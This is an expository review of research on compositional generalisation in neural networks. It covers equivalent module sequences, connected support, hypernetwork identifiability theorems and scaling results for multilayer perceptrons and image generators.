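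The second set contains filter, mode, sort and three other string functions. "Shift" replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, and z with a. "Concatenate" joins a second string to the first, and "union" does the same but drops repeated letters. These functions create many equivalences. Union and concatenate give the same result when no letter repeats, and sort and shift can be applied in either order unless the string contains a z.

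Each sequence had two to six different modules, giving 30 possible sequences of length two and 720 of length six. Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers on a random 80 per cent of the sequences of one length and tested them on the rest. Direct models learned to give only the final output, while step-by-step models learned to write each intermediate output first. An answer counted as correct only if the whole string was right. In some experiments, identity modules padded each sequence to length seven.

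| Modules | Identity modules | Direct models | Step-by-step models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bijections | no | 0% at every length | near-perfect |
| Bijections | yes | near-perfect | near-perfect |
| String functions | no | substantial, especially at lengths 4 to 6 | near-perfect |
| String functions | yes | near-perfect | near-perfect |

The direct models that scored zero had learned their training sequences well enough to apply them to new strings, which memorisation alone would allow. Any sequence of bijections is equivalent to a single table of 26 letters, so a network could store the 576 training sequences of length six as 576 tables, with 14,976 entries in total. The training set had 100,000 examples of six letters each, or about 40 letters per entry. The six original tables have only 156 entries between them, but the direct models did not learn to apply them in new orders. Transformers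 with 12 layers instead of three showed the same pattern.

Identity modules made the test much easier. Six bijections and one identity can form 5,040 sequences, which fall into 720 groups of seven equivalent sequences. After a random 80/20 split, a test sequence has on average 4.8 equivalents in the training set. Pruthi and colleagues found that direct models needed about four or five sequences from a group before they could handle the others, so a random split provides about that many. The network can succeed by learning to ignore the identity, without learning to apply the bijections separately.

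When the test used more or fewer bijections than training, direct models failed even with identity modules, because adding or removing a bijection changes the function. With string functions, they did better when the sequence length was close to the training length. An extra "sort" or "filter" often leaves a string unchanged, so sequences of slightly different lengths can still be equivalent.

### Varying the amount of equivalence

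To vary how much equivalence the training and test sets shared, Pruthi and colleagues first grouped the 720 sequences of six string functions into equivalence classes. They ran each sequence on 1,000 inputs and linked any two that gave the same output on at least 1 per cent of them. Sequences connected by a chain of links formed a class. They then divided the sequences equally between training and test, at first keeping each class whole and then splitting more and more classes between the two.

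When no equivalences were shared, direct models got 0.4 per cent of the test answers right. Accuracy was 10 per cent when half of the equivalences were shared, 45 per cent when 70 per cent were shared, and 78 per cent when all were shared. Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the same task, also improved as sharing increased. Even full sharing did not give perfect accuracy, partly because some equivalences held for only some inputs and some classes had only four to six members.

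*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Hoyeon Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) also shows the need for several examples of an equivalence. A transformer received three symbols. One random table combined the first two into a hidden intermediate symbol, and another combined that with the third to give the answer. If two opening pairs give the same answers with the same third symbols, a learner can infer that the pairs are interchangeable. The transformer's accuracy rose with the number of third symbols that provided this evidence. Accuracy stayed at chance on test inputs that could not be connected to a training example by swapping pairs in this way. The equivalence here is between parts of an input to one fixed task, whereas Pruthi and colleagues compare whole sequences of modules.

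The results also depend on how similar two sequences must be to count as equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues repeated their experiment with five thresholds:

| Outputs that must match | Accuracy, none shared | Accuracy, all shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 75% | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.84 | 0.91 |

At a threshold of 95 per cent, two sequences that agree on 90 per cent of inputs count as different, so one can be in training and the other in the test even when the two sets are supposed to share no functions. A network can then do well on the test by reusing a function that is nearly right. The score of 0.84 in the last row therefore does not show that direct models can compute new functions. For the same reason, removing exact duplicates from a benchmark leaves most of the overlap between training and test functions.

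The 1 per cent threshold has drawbacks too. In the digit example, "add 3, then negate" and "add 3, then double" agree on one digit in ten (both turn 7 into 0), so this rule would call them equivalent even though they disagree on the other nine. With string functions, grouping sequences this loosely can also produce classes whose sequences mostly end the same way. In one large class, most sequences end with union or concatenate followed by shift, and in another they end with union followed by concatenate. Keeping whole classes out of training can therefore withhold particular endings as well as particular functions, and either could lower the score. The bijection experiment avoids this problem because it divides the sequences at random.

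### Direct models that compute new functions

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that direct models fail on sequences that compute new functions. Other experiments suggest that this failure depends on how the models are trained. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, trained two-layer transformers to apply pairs of random permutations to one of 16 symbols and output only the final answer. Eight permutations gave 64 ordered pairs, and training included 45 of them.

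Success depended on weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. Accuracy on the held-out pairs was 15 per cent without it and 91 per cent with it throughout training. When it was used for only 5,000 of the 20,000 training steps, accuracy was 15 per cent if those were the first 5,000 steps and 93 per cent if they came later. Ali's explanation is that the network memorises pairs faster than it learns reusable operations, and that weight decay can favour those operations only once memorisation is further along than that learning.

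Equivalence can't explain the high scores. Two unrelated permutations of 16 symbols agree on one symbol on average, so reusing a memorised pair would give far lower accuracy. The models of Pruthi and colleagues also had weight decay, but they processed six-letter strings and trained on only 24 pairs at length two. No experiment has established which of these differences matters. Ali's method also failed on the "jump" test in SCAN.

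In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025), Zhang, Lin and colleagues used four operations: add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8. The order of two operations does not affect the result, so they held out both orders of "subtract 2" and "subtract 8". No other pair subtracts 10 in total, so the function was new as well as the sequences. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) uses the same split and states that the operations commute.

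The networks of Zhang and colleagues solved the held-out pair when they started with small weights and had enough weight decay. With less favourable settings, some networks learned the training pairs but failed on the held-out pair. These networks still usually gave the same answer for both orders of that pair, so they had learned that order did not matter without learning what each operation did.

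Ramesh and colleagues also found that direct models could handle new pairings of a letter substitution with a rearrangement of the string. Equivalence does not seem to explain this. So the zero score on bijections is a clear result for one training set-up, but it does not establish a general limit on direct models.

### Module coverage

A test can also be hard because familiar modules appear in unfamiliar places. Pruthi and colleagues measure this shift in module coverage by comparing how often each module occurs in each position. For one position, the divergence is

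D = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is a module's share of that position in the test, q is its share in training, and the sum runs over the modules. The overall figure is the average across positions.

In the digit example, "add 3" and "negate" each come first in a quarter of the training sequences and half of the test sequences. "Double" comes first in half of the training sequences but in none of the test sequences. The divergence is therefore ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 2, or 0.69, and the second position gives the same value. The divergence would be infinite if a test used a module in a position where it never appeared in training.

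The same formula can compare the frequencies of neighbouring pairs. For tests on new sequences of two modules, the divergence is always infinite, because the held-out pair never appears in training. The measure is more useful for longer sequences, which can be new even when all their neighbouring pairs appeared in training.

Pruthi and colleagues created a gradual shift by favouring half of the modules at each position in training and the other half in the test. In the most extreme version, the favoured modules had 220 times the sampling weight of the others. Accuracy fell steadily as the divergence between positions grew, for both direct and step-by-step models, and it fell faster with string functions than with bijections. Step-by-step models with absolute positions were more sensitive than those with relative positions.

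Changing the neighbouring pairs mattered less for bijections, unless some test pairs never appeared in training. Models were more sensitive to unfamiliar pairs with string functions.

Favouring certain modules also makes the training set less varied. In one version of the experiment, the number of different training sequences fell from 360 to 50. Pruthi and colleagues therefore trained comparison models on the same number of different sequences, but sampled them evenly. After this correction, the effect of the shift was smaller but still significant.

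Changes in length also affect coverage. When padded to length seven, a sequence of six modules has one identity and a sequence of two has five. If the identities are spread evenly, moving from the first kind to the second gives a divergence of 0.84. This helps explain why step-by-step models did well only near the length they had trained on.

Equivalent sequences caused a different problem for step-by-step models. With string functions, these models sometimes gave the right final answer after writing incorrect intermediate outputs. With bijections and no identity modules, they scored the same on final answers as on complete solutions. When several routes lead to the same answer, a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model followed the requested route.

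### Different programs for the same problem

Real programs can also be equivalent, since two programmers can solve the same problem in different ways. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, includes several solutions to each problem. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model from 2024, to predict the outputs of such programs. They selected nine functions with six solutions each. They then varied how many of these functions (none, five or all nine) had four of their solutions in the fine-tuning data, and kept the total number of examples the same.

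Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially when training included other solutions to the same problem, but only slightly otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this, so the model was not just matching names to answers. Accuracy also improved on a few functions without an equivalent in training. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that training may have contained similar functions under other names.

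The researchers do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement. Solutions to one problem can differ in length, structure and the libraries they use, and the experiment could not control for these differences. The researchers also assume that the model had not trained on output prediction before fine-tuning. They checked this by testing the original model, but that test can't rule out earlier exposure to the programs themselves.

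Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for a similar overlap. They looked for items that required the same solution as a test item but used different wording or code. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems from the programming site CodeForces. No standard method for removing test items from training data caught more than 6.5 per cent of these duplicates.

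Training on such duplicates can also raise scores on items that weren't duplicated. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. It did not rise on a related benchmark, although the model scored close to chance there. The model had not trained on reworded versions of the other half, so equivalence between individual items can't explain the improvement on that half. A new function may therefore be easier than it looks when the test format is familiar.

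### A functional definition of "unseen"

Pruthi and colleagues propose that a test sequence should count as truly out of distribution only if its end-to-end function differs from that of every training sequence. Under this definition, success on a sequence equivalent to a training sequence is weak evidence of composition, but not evidence against it, because a model with separate, correct modules would also pass.

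The definition also depends on the inputs. "Sort, then shift" and "shift, then sort" give the same result for "banana" but different results for "pizza". If training contains only the first sequence, testing the second is informative only for strings with a z. Benchmarks could separately score the inputs on which no training sequence gives the right answer.

Pruthi and colleagues' criterion helps clarify what the compositional recursive learner's two main tests measured, although they do not apply it to that learner. In multilingual arithmetic, the held-out pairings of languages require new functions. No training problem asks for a Spanish answer to a Pig Latin expression, and the same expression with any other target language has a different answer. Even under the 1 per cent threshold, nothing in training would count as equivalent. The learner can reach the answer by several equivalent routes,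 but all are new for that pairing.

The recurrent network that Chang and colleagues used for comparison passed the five-term version of this test with about ten times as much data. It gave its answers without intermediate steps, so it is another example of a direct model computing a new function. The task may suit such a network because the input language affects how it reads the expression and the target language affects only how it writes the answer.

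The image task is harder to classify. Rotating a digit and then enlarging it gives the same picture as doing the two in reverse order. If Chang and colleagues had allowed both orders, one could have been in training and the other in the test. They avoided this by always scaling first, then rotating, then shifting, so each held-out combination changes the image in a way that no training combination does and requires a new correction.

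But the learner's final task is to identify the digit, and a 7 has the same label however it has been rotated or shifted. Every combination of transformations therefore requires the same function from image to label, and only the images are new. The test is compositional in the corrections the learner has to make, but if we consider only the labels, it is an ordinary change of inputs. A monolithic classifier could pass it by recognising digits in unfamiliar positions, without learning separate corrections for size, rotation and position.

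## Which combinations must appear in training

Modules that are trained only with each other can become coupled, so a network can fit every training example and still fail on a new combination. Suppose a network learns four operations on single digits, "add 3", "double", "negate" and "square", keeping only the last digit of each result. It trains only on "add 3, then double" and "negate, then square", with only the final answers as targets. Its "negate" module could give a digit that is 1 too high, as long as its "square" module subtracts 1 before squaring. The two errors cancel in training. But in the new sequence "add 3, then square", the network correctly turns 4 into 7, then squares 6 instead of 7 and returns 6, the last digit of 36, when the correct answer is 9, the last digit of 49.

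Training on "negate, then double" as well would expose this fault, because the modules would turn 4 into 7 and then 7 into 4, but the correct answer is 2. Whether the training data determine the result of a new combination therefore depends on which modules appear together in training.

### Compositional and connected support

*Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) states two conditions on the training combinations. Training has compositional support if every module appears in at least one combination. It has connected support if the modules cannot be split into two groups that never appear together in a combination. The training set with two sequences has compositional support because all four operations occur in it, but it lacks connected support because "add 3" and "double" never occur with "negate" or "square". Adding the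 sequence "negate, then double" connects the two groups.

We can draw each module as a dot and join any two that appear together in training with a line. Support is connected if we can get from any dot to any other by following the lines. Ten modules can form 45 pairs, but nine well-chosen pairs are enough to connect them all.

The "jump" test in SCAN lacks connected support in this sense, because "jump" appears in training only by itself. Adding a few combinations with "jump" to the training data provided the missing connection and raised accuracy sharply.

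### Two networks that training cannot tell apart

The same ambiguity can arise when modules act together instead of in sequence. One example is a network that takes a single number, x, and adds the outputs of two hidden ReLU units. Each unit multiplies x by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Each module is a pair of weights, one per unit, and using two modules together means adding their weights unit by unit.

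| Modules in use | Weights in network 1 | Weights in network 2 | Output of network 1 at x = 2 | Output of network 2 at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| c | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| a and c | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |

With either module alone, the two networks agree for every x. Module c gives −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, whichever of the two units computes it. With both modules, the weights in network 1 cancel and the output is always 0, while network 2 gives |x|. Training on a and c separately has compositional support but not connected support, and it can't show which network is right.

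Suppose that network 2 is right and that a third module, b, has the weights (1, −1). Training also includes the combinations a with b and b with c. To give the correct outputs for a with b, network 1 would have to use either (1, −1) or (−2, 2) for b. At x = 2, b with c would then give 0 or 4 instead of the correct 2, so training with b as a link between a and c rules out network 1.

Connected support alone does not guarantee that a network will generalise correctly to unseen combinations. A network with a = (0.5, 0.5), b = (1.5, −1.5) and c = (−0.5, −0.5) fits all four training tasks but wrongly gives 0 for a with c.

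### A guarantee for modular hypernetworks

Schug and colleagues proved such a guarantee for a type of hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. Theirs adds up stored sets of weights in chosen amounts:

W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M,

where W is the first layer of the network that performs the task, each Θ is a module, and each z is the amount of that module. A task is a choice of amounts, most of them zero. One hypernetwork, the teacher, generates the tasks. A second, the student, receives inputs and correct outputs for each task but not the amounts, so it has to learn the modules and work out the amounts itself.

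The theorem shows that if the student fits the training tasks perfectly, its modules can also solve every other task the teacher can generate, combining any number of modules in any amounts. The result requires compositional and connected support, inputs that cover the whole input space, and amounts that vary continuously during training. The student must have as many modules and hidden units as the teacher. The input must have at least as many dimensions as there are modules, and no module may give two hidden units weights that are multiples of each other. With only one input number, any two weights are multiples of each other, so the theorem does not cover the example above.

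The proof tracks which hidden unit in the student corresponds to which hidden unit in the teacher. Fitting one group of tasks perfectly determines this correspondence for the modules in that group. If two groups share a module, the correspondence must be the same in both. Connected support links all the groups through shared modules, so the same correspondence holds for every module.

Three tasks with randomly chosen amounts are enough for each pair of modules included in training. Twenty modules need 19 linked pairs, and therefore 57 tasks, although there are more than a million ways to choose which modules to use. The number of tasks grows linearly with the number of modules, while the number of combinations grows exponentially.

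Identification up to a linear transformation means that each student module is a weighted mixture of teacher modules, and one fixed linear map converts the teacher's amounts into the student's. The student therefore doesn't have to learn each teacher module separately. If the teacher has modules A and B, the student may learn A + B and A − B, and can recover A by adding half of each.

The guarantee is only that suitable amounts exist for every new task, and the student still needs examples of that task to find them. The compositional recursive learner, by contrast, received only the expression and the target language for a new pairing.

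Extra capacity can also break the guarantee. Suppose the teacher has one ReLU unit and three modules, A, B and C, and training includes A with B, and B with C. A student with three units could compute

ReLU(A + B) + ReLU(B + C) − ReLU(B),

where each letter stands for what that module contributes to the unit's input, or 0 if the task does not use it. This is correct for both training pairs, because the unwanted terms cancel. But if all three modules are in use and contribute 2, −1 and 2, the student gives 2 and the teacher gives 3.

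### Hypernetworks trained on limited data

Schug and colleagues then tested hypernetworks on a harder version of the problem, in which the teacher controlled several layers and the student had to infer each task from 256 examples. They trained on three-quarters of the module combinations and held out the rest. The students had four times as many modules and hidden units as the teacher, so the experiment did not meet all the conditions of the theorem.

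Two monolithic systems with similar numbers of weights were trained for comparison: MAML, which adjusts the whole network to each task, and ANIL, which adjusts only the last layer. The table gives accuracy on held-out combinations of two of the eight modules.

| Most modules in a training task | ANIL (%) | MAML (%) | Linear hypernetwork (%) | Nonlinear hypernetwork (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.9 | 49.2 | 30.6 | 30.5 |
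| 2 | 59.8 | 60.5 | 87.5 | 95.9 |
| 4 | 59.8 | 61.4 | 92.3 | 95.3 |
| 8 | 59.0 | 59.8 | 88.3 | 93.0 |

The first row shows the effect of disconnected support. When each training task used a single module, the hypernetworks did worse on pairs than the monolithic systems. When training included pairs, the hypernetworks did much better than the monolithic systems, but they did worse if one module was missing from training altogether.

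With up to two modules per task, the monolithic systems ANIL and MAML scored only 60 and 61 per cent on the training tasks, about the same as on the held-out ones. They had failed to learn the training tasks, so their low held-out scores are weak evidence of whether they could recombine what they had learned.

The hypernetworks also did not generalise to every combination, although the theorem would allow it. After training on tasks with at most two modules, the nonlinear hypernetwork scored 78 per cent on tasks with four modules and 33 per cent on tasks with all eight. The linear hypernetwork scored 83 and 61 per cent. Schug and colleagues found that more adjustment steps on each new task helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

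A separate comparison kept the number of training combinations similar and changed only how those combinations connected the modules. Both training sets included each of the eight modules alone. One linked the modules in a ring, and the other paired modules only within two groups of four. With the ring, a linear map could recover how much of each module the teacher used from the student's amounts almost perfectly, even in held-out combinations, but it did much worse with the separate groups. The nonlinear hypernetwork, which the theorem does not cover, showed the same difference.

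The effect also appeared in a setting with no teacher network, where a simulated agent collects coloured objects and each task adds together at most three of eight sets of colour preferences. The hypernetworks predicted the value of the agent's actions less accurately for new combinations when training had kept two groups of preferences apart. Gangloff and Hůla's puzzle experiment, which also separated two groups of rules, fits the same pattern.

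### When one module hides another

Even with connected support, a fault can go undetected if a module discards information. In the example with four operations on digits, suppose that "negate" gives a digit 5 too high and that "square" subtracts 5 before squaring. Doubling hides an error of 5, so "negate, then double" no longer exposes the fault, and all three training sequences give correct answers. But "add 3, then square" turns 4 into 4 instead of 9.

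Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, studied this problem with images of two coloured shapes, one of which can cover part of the other. They describe each image as

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂)),

where z₁ and z₂ give the position, shape, size and colour of the two objects, φ₁ and φ₂ draw them separately, and C combines the drawings. Their version of compositional support is stricter than having each object appear somewhere. Every description of an object that occurs in the test must also occur in training.

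Their second condition, sufficient support, concerns what the combined image reveals. If the front object always covers the same part of the back one, no amount of such data can show what is underneath. For each description of an object, the training examples that contain it must together reveal the whole drawing. In mathematical terms,

rank Σ ∂C/∂φₖ = M,

where the sum runs over a set of those examples and M is the number of values in the drawing. The derivative measures how the final image responds to changes in the drawing, and is zero for hidden pixels.

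Wiedemer and colleagues proved that a model with both kinds of support handles all new combinations if it fits the training distribution perfectly. The proof requires that the model has the correct combining function C built in, that the functions are differentiable, and that the model's drawings match the true ones for at least one training example. Each training image comes with the true descriptions of both objects.

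In the experiment, training images varied one object at a time while the other kept one of a few standard forms. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The monolithic network scored 0.948 on familiar kinds of image but −0.500 over all combinations. The network with separate drawing functions scored 0.957 on familiar kinds and 0.951 over all combinations. The monolithic network scored 0.931 when it trained on random combinations, so it had enough capacity for the task.

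Violating the conditions lowered the second network's R² over all combinations. When training omitted a range of positions, R² fell to 0.895, with the errors concentrated in the missing range. When the two objects were always so close together that part of the back one stayed hidden, R² fell to 0.589 and varied widely between runs. But a version with transparent drawings scored 0.979 even though it could not satisfy the rank condition, which shows that the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary.

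Knowledge built into a network can also replace some of the missing data. Wiedemer and colleagues point out that a network that treats all positions alike may still work when training leaves out some positions, and that using one drawing function for both objects would allow a much smaller training set.

### Why every guarantee needs assumptions

A method with no assumptions about how parts combine has no basis for choosing one answer over another for an unseen combination. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) formalised this as a no-free-lunch theorem in *A General Theory for Compositional Generalization*. They add up a method's chances of finding the right rule across every possible rule relating one combination of concepts to another. The total is the same for any two methods that choose from equally many functions. The theorem assumes that each method fits the training combinations perfectly,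 can represent the true rule, and has a distinct function for each rule it might learn.

If a single digit problem is held out of training and any of the ten digits could be the right answer, there are ten possible rules. Whichever digit a method answers, it is right under exactly one of them. An advantage on one kind of rule therefore comes with a disadvantage on others. Some methods can still do better than others on arithmetic, because most of the possible rules have no regularity at all.

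Fu and colleagues also give a positive result for problems in which changing one concept has the same effect whatever the other is. Such a problem can be solved with unlimited data if every value of each concept appears in training, the rule can be determined from the training distributions, and the method can represent any function. They describe problems without this independence, such as multiplication, as an open challenge. Changing one number from 2 to 3 adds 4 to the product if the other number is 4, and 7 if it is 7. But the same change multiplies both products by 1.5, so whether two concepts act independently can depend on how we describe the change.

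### A necessary and sufficient condition

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, Li (2025) proposes a necessary and sufficient condition for guaranteeing compositional generalisation. The network's steps must match the steps of the task. On the training data, each internal value must correspond to only one true intermediate value, and there must be no more internal values than true ones.

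Li illustrates this with three binary inputs and exclusive-or, which gives 1 if two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The task applies exclusive-or to the first two inputs, then to that result and the third input. Training includes six of the eight possible combinations and leaves out 100 and 110. The network has one part for each step but never receives the intermediate result.

The model would fail to generalise if it used too many internal values. If the first part gave a different value for each of the four combinations of the first two inputs, the second part would never have received the value for 10 with a third input of 0 during training. If 10 and 01 share a value, the training example 010 has already trained the second part to handle 100. Li encourages this sharing by adding noise to the internal values and penalising large ones.

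Too little training data causes a different failure. Without the examples 001 and 011, the first part could pass on only the second input. This fits the remaining four examples but gives the wrong answers for 100 and 110. In 25 runs, the full method got every test answer right. The network got every test answer wrong when Li removed the matching structure, the examples 001 and 011, or the noise and penalty.

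The sufficiency half of the theorem explains how familiar steps can produce a correct answer even when their combination is unfamiliar. The necessity half is less informative because it assumes much of its conclusion. Its premise is that a model can be guaranteed to generalise only if each of its parts has already received, in training, every input it will receive in the test, or if something equivalent holds. Li verified the proof by computer, so any doubt concerns that premise, not the derivation. Li acknowledges that a network may still generalise without a guarantee.

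### What the theorems leave out

Schug and colleagues, Wiedemer and colleagues, and Li all assume a perfect fit to the training data in their guarantees. Schug and colleagues and Fu and colleagues assume unlimited data in theirs. With finite data, the requirements can be much larger. Schug and colleagues found that fewer examples per task lowered accuracy on held-out combinations, and that the number of tasks needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy appeared to grow unfavourably as they added modules. Wiedemer and colleagues list the effect of small training errors as an open question. A small error in one module could matter little when the modules' outputs are added together, but could grow when other modules act on that module's output in sequence.

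Even when a solution exists that fits the data and generalises, gradient descent may not find it. Schug and colleagues do not guarantee that training reaches the modular solution, and they note that modular networks often collapse into monolithic ones. In Ali's experiment with pairs of permutations, the same training pairs led to success on the held-out pairs only with weight decay.

Whether image generators can produce unseen combinations also depends on their training. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, trained two kinds of model on four of the eight combinations of three two-valued properties, such as hair colour and smiling. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from continuous values, produced the unseen combinations well, but a model that predicts discrete image codes did not. Changing the second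 model's outputs from discrete codes to continuous values brought most of the improvement.

The labels also mattered. When Farid and colleagues randomly omitted each property from the training labels 10 per cent of the time, the diffusion model failed on several new combinations, even though the test labels were complete. The training images still contained the same combinations, but the model had to infer the missing properties.

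The conditions are hardest to apply when nobody knows what the parts are. Wiedemer and colleagues supplied the description of each object and the rule for combining the objects, and Li supplied the order of the steps. Schug and colleagues let the student infer the modules, but they could check for connected support only because they had built the teacher. Ordinary text and photographs can be divided into parts in many ways, and a training set may have connected support under one division but not under another.

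## Ordinary networks: scale and linear structure

The strongest guarantees for new combinations apply to networks whose built-in structure matches the task. Redhardt and colleagues found that a multilayer perceptron, a plain fully connected network, can generalise to new combinations without such structure if it is large enough and trains on enough different combinations of modules.

### Tasks made by adding weight matrices

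Their tasks come from a hyperteacher, the same kind of teacher that Schug and colleagues used for their theorem. It makes each task by adding together at most K of its M modules (weight matrices), in amounts between 0.5 and 1. The task then turns an input x into

y = Ω ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + … + z_MΘ_M)x),

where each Θ is a module, each z is its amount (0 for unused modules), and Ω is a final layer that all tasks share. The student is a multilayer perceptron that receives x and a description of the task and has to output y. Nothing in its design separates one module from another. The modules act together, not in sequence.

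The number of possible tasks grows roughly as M^K. There are 560 ways to choose three of 16 modules and 906,192 ways to choose six of 32, not counting variation in the amounts. Redhardt and colleagues held out up to 99.9 per cent of the tasks. For a given held-out share, the student did better on the held-out tasks when the family of tasks was larger. This makes sense because a small share of a large family still contains many tasks. One per cent of 906,192 is more than 9,000 combinations, whereas one per cent of 560 is about six, barely enough for each of the 16 modules to appear once.

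The number of training tasks the student needed to reach an R² of 0.95 on held-out tasks also grew, but much more slowly than the total number of tasks. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than multilayer perceptrons. A teacher with three hidden layers instead of one made the problem harder, but more tasks still helped. Redhardt and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world, where each task combines several preferences for objects.

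Larger students also did better, given enough data. This was not a foregone conclusion, since a larger network can also memorise more training tasks.

### A compact solution exists

Redhardt and colleagues suggest that large networks find the general solution because it is much simpler than memorising every task. They prove that a multilayer perceptron can match any hyperteacher to within an error of ε using a number of neurons proportional to

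1/√ε + M.

For modules of fixed size, with bounded inputs and weights, the number of neurons grows only linearly with the number of modules, while the number of tasks to memorise grows roughly as M^K.

The proof builds the network explicitly. Its first layer adds up the stored matrices in the amounts that the task description gives. The next layers multiply the combined weights by the input x. ReLU units can't multiply two numbers exactly, so the network uses the identity

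ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4.

The network computes each product from two squares. For example, 3 × 5 is ((3 + 5)² − (3 − 5)²)/4, or 15. The network approximates each square with straight segments, and ten segments between 0 and 1 keep the error below 0.003. The last layers add the products, then apply the ReLU and the teacher's final layer. If the teacher has more modules, only the parts that handle the list of amounts have to grow.

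The theorem shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training finds it. Redhardt and colleagues cite evidence that gradient descent often favours simple solutions, but leave open under what conditions it would reliably find this one.

### Common and rare modules

More training tasks help only if they include the right combinations of modules. Redhardt and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the training tasks, using 16 modules and up to three per task. The student generalised poorly when one module was missing from training or when two groups of modules never appeared together. They also extended the earlier argument for connected support, made for hypernetworks, to any student, since the ambiguity lies in the training data.

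Uneven training hurt generalisation only in some cases. The student still generalised well when every training task included at least one of a small set of popular modules. But its accuracy on held-out tasks dropped noticeably when some modules appeared in only about one training task each, even though support was connected.

In principle, one task can be enough to learn a rare module, because a student that has already learned the task's other modules could subtract their contribution. But a network can also easily memorise a single task, which makes it less likely to learn the general solution. A dataset with connected support can therefore still be unsuitable if some modules rarely appear in it.

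### Reading the modules from the activations

The compact solution in the proof starts from a plain list of the amounts. Redhardt and colleagues described the tasks in six ways to test whether networks need the amounts in this form. They measured linear decodability, which is how well a linear map can recover the amounts from a network's activations, by fitting the map on training tasks and testing it on held-out ones. The figures below are R² values for 16 modules, with up to three per task.

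| Description of the task | Amounts read from the description | Amounts read from the third hidden layer | Accuracy on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of amounts | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| The same list, rotated into new coordinates | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| List scrambled by an invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| List with intervals of values shuffled | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
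| Examples of inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the last three rows, a linear map can't fully recover the amounts from the description, but it can recover most of them from the third hidden layer. So the networks turned the description into a form much closer to the plain list.

Redhardt and colleagues also found that decodability and accuracy rose together. For each description, they compared networks of different sizes, and a linear fit between the two measures explained 84 to 93 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The plain list is the most informative case because it shows that a convenient description is not enough if the network does not preserve the information in it. The amounts are fully readable at the input, but in networks that failed on held-out tasks, deeper layers had lost them.

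They also prove that a successful student's task description must identify the modules. If the student is right 99 per cent of the time and any two tasks agree on less than 80 per cent of inputs, some decoder can recover the correct task from its description with a probability of at least 90 per cent. This decoder can be arbitrarily complicated, and it works on the description instead of the hidden layers, so the evidence for linear structure in the hidden layers comes from experiments and not from the proof.

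The same measure tracks success in image generation. Redhardt and colleagues tested FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion, all released in 2023 or 2024, on 27 kinds of prompt, such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". They used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check whether each image contained the right parts. They also tested whether a linear classifier could identify the same parts from the generator's activations. The table shows the share of the variation in success between kinds of prompt that decodability explained.

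| Image generator | R² |
|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.50 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 medium | 0.66 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 0.76 |

This evidence is weaker than that from the hyperteacher. No one controlled the generators' training data, so some combinations may have appeared in it. For three of the four generators, the activations came from the second-to-last block. Activations that late probably contain much of the finished image, so a classifier would likely have trouble finding the melon in them if it is missing from the image.

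### More images or more combinations

Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of different tasks. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated this variety from the number of examples. They trained image classifiers to recognise two properties at once, such as the colour and identity of a digit. Each property had n possible values, and each value appeared in k training combinations. They tested the classifiers on all the other combinations.

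When each property had three values and each value appeared in two combinations during training, the networks got nearly all familiar combinations right but did much worse on new ones. Their accuracy on coloured digits fell by about 78 percentage points, to roughly 22 per cent, which is below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The design helps explain this, because a network tested on a red 3 was trained on red only with the digits 1 and 2, which makes redness evidence against a 3.

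More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem. With one combination per value, accuracy was still 60 to 80 per cent lower on new combinations after the number of images was quadrupled. That case is extreme, because each colour occurs with only one shape, so a network can name the shape from the colour alone. But extra images also did not help in an experiment on photographs of real objects with two combinations per value.

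Training on more combinations did help. Uselis and colleagues trained a standard image network on 60,000 coloured digits. Its accuracy on new combinations was 66.0 per cent when each digit had appeared in four of the ten colours, and 95.1 per cent when each had appeared in eight. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test combinations to choose the best point in training.

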